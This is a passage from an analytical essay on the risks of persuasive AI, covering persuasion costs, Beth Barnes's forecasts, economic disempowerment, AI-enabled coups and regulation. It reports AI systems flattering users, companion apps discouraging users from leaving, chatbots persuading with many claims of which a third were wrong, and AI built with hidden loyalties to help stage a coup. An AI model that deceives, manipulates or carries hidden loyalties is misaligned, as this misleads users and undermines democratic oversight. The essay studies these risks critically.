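In the final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3p, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6p, even though the canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither type of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

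### What it costs to change a mind

A campaign also has to get people to listen. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, bought $199.74 of advertising on Meta's platforms to invite people to talk to a political chatbot, and got 55 conversations. That is $3.63 each, plus about 5 cents to run the model. In their survey experiment, a conversation raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points at a follow-up some weeks later. If the same holds for people who answer an advertisement, each person persuaded costs

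$3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74.

Recruiting people through a paid survey site brought the cost of persuading someone with the chatbot down to $48. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading someone with YouTube advertisements costs $100, about twice as much.

That comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the chatbot would keep its full effect in the real world, while advertisements would keep only 1% of the effect measured in a survey. The researchers discounted the advertisements because people on YouTube look away from them, whereas survey participants have to watch. But 1% was the lowest estimate from the twelve experts they asked, and the median was 14%. With the median, the advertisements would cost only about $7 per person persuaded, so it is far from clear that chatbots are a cheaper way to persuade strangers.

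Nearly all of the $74 it takes to persuade one person pays for getting people to talk to the model, so making the model free would only lower the cost to $73. A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't have that expense, so at 5 cents a conversation and the same 5-point effect, it could persuade someone for about $1. Cheap AI therefore increases the incentive most for companies that already have people's attention, and for anyone able to pay or pressure those companies. However, users who came for help with something else may not want to hear about immigration, and the company would risk losing their trust.

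The newer experiments report average shifts on a scale, not how many extra people changed sides, so we can't repeat the same calculation, but we can work out a cost per point. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost about £33, or £4.70 per point. If the AI's longer replies cost 10p per conversation, its cost per point is less than a penny. Including the £2.80 or so that each participant earned for listening raises this to about 22p per point, or roughly £1.50 for each point that was still there months later.

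### What Barnes got right

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI researcher Beth Barnes argued that many groups would want persuasive AI for their own reasons. Advertisers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and she guessed that states were spending tens of billions on propaganda. Ideological groups would want it too, and entertainment companies would develop lifelike characters anyway. Advertisements in chatbots and companion apps that discourage users from leaving when they say goodbye suggest that her argument has held up fairly well.

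She also thought that persuasion would be easy to train, because a developer can ask people afterwards if they changed their minds. She imagined spending $100 million to pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats. The 2025 study used 56,283 conversations to train a judge that picked the most persuasive of a dozen or more replies. At Barnes's rates, those conversations would have cost less than $200,000. With the judge's help, a small open model became at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. But the judge was built on GPT-4o, and it raised the persuasiveness of models that leading companies had already refined by less than a point on average.

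She correctly warned that assistants trained on customer feedback would tell people what they wanted to hear. An OpenAI update did this in 2025 and was withdrawn. In her pessimistic scenario for 2026, nearly all teenagers try an AI companion. In a 2025 survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers had tried one.

She was less accurate about how AI would persuade. She guessed that it would rely more on rhetorical flourish, shared group identity and feigned empathy than on carefully thought-out argument. Making many checkable claims turned out to work better, although a third of the claims were wrong, so this wasn't carefully thought-out argument either.

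Barnes doubted that AI would become extremely persuasive because natural selection should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change what someone does. People who inherited such a weakness could have been exploited by others. The evidence is mixed. In experiments, a few minutes of text from a stranger changed opinions and small donations by more than this argument might suggest. But most of the change in opinion disappeared, and giving up part of a £1 bonus is a minor action. The participants also had no particular reason to distrust their partner. The experiments didn't try Barnes's hardest test, in which someone knows that the AI may be lying but still comes to trust it over other sources for several days.

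The argument applies less to an AI that someone has known for months, since it is no longer a stranger. Barnes thought an assistant or companion might influence its user about as much as an opinionated friend or spouse does. She gave each a 30% chance of becoming possible at least a year before AI could make long-range plans, and called her numbers "very made-up". Experiments with short conversations can't show whether she was right, because trust takes time to grow.

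### When nobody needs your work

Persuasive AI is useful only to actors who care what people think or do. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful actors may stop caring. They expect companies to stop hiring juniors first and then replace staff level by level up to the chief executive, because rivals that did so would undercut any company that held back. In their illustration, an AI system does a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Once machines provide their income, firms and governments lose their incentive to educate people or keep them content.

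In the earlier example, a worker's labour was worth 100 to the employer and cost 60 in wages or 65 by force. Suppose a machine can do the same work for 30. The employer buys the machine and keeps 70, which is more than either wages or force would leave. Workers can compete only by accepting less than 30. If the machine's cost falls to 10 and a person needs 20 to live on, no wage that a person could live on would compete with the machine. Forced labour would also be too expensive, because the employer would have to feed the worker. Full automation would therefore remove the main economic motive for serfdom and slavery, but it would leave a motive to ignore people or to take their land.

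Automation also removes the protection people get from being needed as workers. When a boss or ruler treats people harshly, they normally strike or work badly. If machines do the work, a strike does no damage, and a government can imprison half a city without losing tax revenue from wages. Repression could then become more attractive even though people have less to offer.

All of this assumes that machines replace nearly everyone. Drago and Laine concede that regulation, unions and cautious managers could slow the process, and that robots are further behind than software. They also cite a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as machines take over the last human tasks, but fall sharply and then recover if some tasks stay human. People could also keep working for one another if they still had enough land and equipment.

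Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they can't run without them. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI takes over these roles, all three systems could drift away from what people want. The drift could reinforce itself, for instance when companies that depend on AI lobby for laws that favour its use. This can happen without any AI seeking power or anyone setting out to control people, so the argument doesn't depend on the convergence thesis.

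One could object that people would still own the machines and could vote for a share of the proceeds. If AI systems did what their owners and users asked, they could also warn people that they were gradually losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes and property are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them, and that these institutions have so far needed people's cooperation. This warning seems right, but it doesn't establish how fast those protections would erode, or that voters would do nothing to stop it.

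### Coups with fewer accomplices

The need for cooperation protects people most visibly when someone tries to seize power. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow sent troops against the Russian parliament building, but an elite unit refused to storm it, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for such cooperation. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later adopts. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan the coup or break into military networks.

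Suppose a coup needs ten army units, each has an 80% chance of obeying, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If the units decide independently, the coup succeeds with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the units are instead machines that all run the same AI system, with the same 80% chance of obeying, they all obey or all refuse, so the coup succeeds 80% of the time. Those odds might well persuade an ambitious general who would never have tried it at 11%.

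Developers could defend against this by training the system to refuse unlawful orders. By the same arithmetic, if it refuses 99% of the time, the plot almost always fails. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules of this kind, along with audits for hidden loyalties and wider access to powerful systems. A system that reliably refuses would protect people better than relying on ten colonels to refuse, but only as long as the plotters can't retrain it.

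### Are oil states a good guide?

Drago and Laine compare the intelligence curse to the one economists associate with oil. Drago notes in an earlier essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, that advanced AI, like oil, takes enormous wealth to exploit and that a few players would control it. A government that lives on oil money doesn't need to tax its citizens' work, so it has less reason to educate them or give them a say.

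Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that depended more on oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that such countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no sign that oil made them more authoritarian. In 2014 Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered that the harm began in the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies and started keeping most of the profit. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the money. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, so a government would have to tax or seize the income from AI before the comparison with oil fully applied.

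Norway is the best-known exception. It was already a stable democracy with strong unions when companies struck oil there in 1969. Its voters have since made sure that the state saves most of the revenue and still spends heavily on schools and health. With AI, people may likewise need to secure their share of the wealth while their labour is still needed.

In Oman, people did benefit without having a vote. When Sultan Qaboos overthrew his father in 1970, the country had three modern schools and a rebellion in the south. He spent oil money on schools, clinics and roads. Perhaps he wanted to develop the country, but the rebellion gave him another reason to spend it. In early 2011, as protests toppled the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, Saudi Arabia's king announced roughly $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. A ruler may share wealth with people whose work he hardly needs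 if he thinks they could overthrow him.

Gulf states have also depended on millions of foreign workers, and several long had laws that let employers decide whether these workers could change jobs. The states thus gave benefits to citizens, who were dangerous but not very useful, and restricted the migrants, whom they needed and who might leave. This fits the idea that control is most useful when an actor needs people who can refuse.

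The comparison with oil probably understates one danger. An oil-rich ruler still needs thousands of armed people to police the country and has to keep them loyal, while a ruler whose machines could do that work might not. If cameras and robots also made revolts hopeless, that ruler would no longer have the Saudi king's reason to spend.

### What could push back

Rival persuaders should partly cancel each other out, as rival lobbyists do. If one side has AI, the other has only human debaters, and their effects simply subtract, the side with AI is ahead by about five points at first. Months later, the measured gap between AI and human persuaders was only 1.5 points. The effects don't cancel when all the persuaders want the same thing, as AI companies do when they encourage people to use chatbots more. And if both sides rent the same model, its owner can favour one of them. Hackenburg and colleagues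 warn that this could shift power to the companies that supply persuasive AI even if everyone has equal access to it.

People might also become wary of arguments from machines, though there is little sign of it yet. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot that said it was an AI was just as persuasive as one that said it was human. A law that only required chatbots to disclose that they are AIs would therefore do little to make persuasion more expensive.

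AI may do more to help people resist. Someone who hears 37 claims in 14 minutes can't check them all, since at two minutes each that would take over an hour. Software can check them much faster, and in the 2025 study an automated checker's accuracy ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Barnes hoped that people would use trustworthy AI systems to filter what they read, but she thought they would have to adopt them before persuasive AI became widespread. After that, whoever controlled the persuasive systems could also persuade people to trust a deceptive filter.

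The law can make some kinds of influence more expensive. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €700 million, so even a 5% chance of the full fine would outweigh a gain of €30 million. But a chatbot that gives people large numbers of one-sided facts may not count as manipulative, and that method worked best in the experiments. Limiting how fast and how much a chatbot may write when it argues about politics would target that method directly, since the AI lost its advantage at human speed. Regulators would have to decide which conversations count as political, and people who wanted a long answer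 would have to wait for it.
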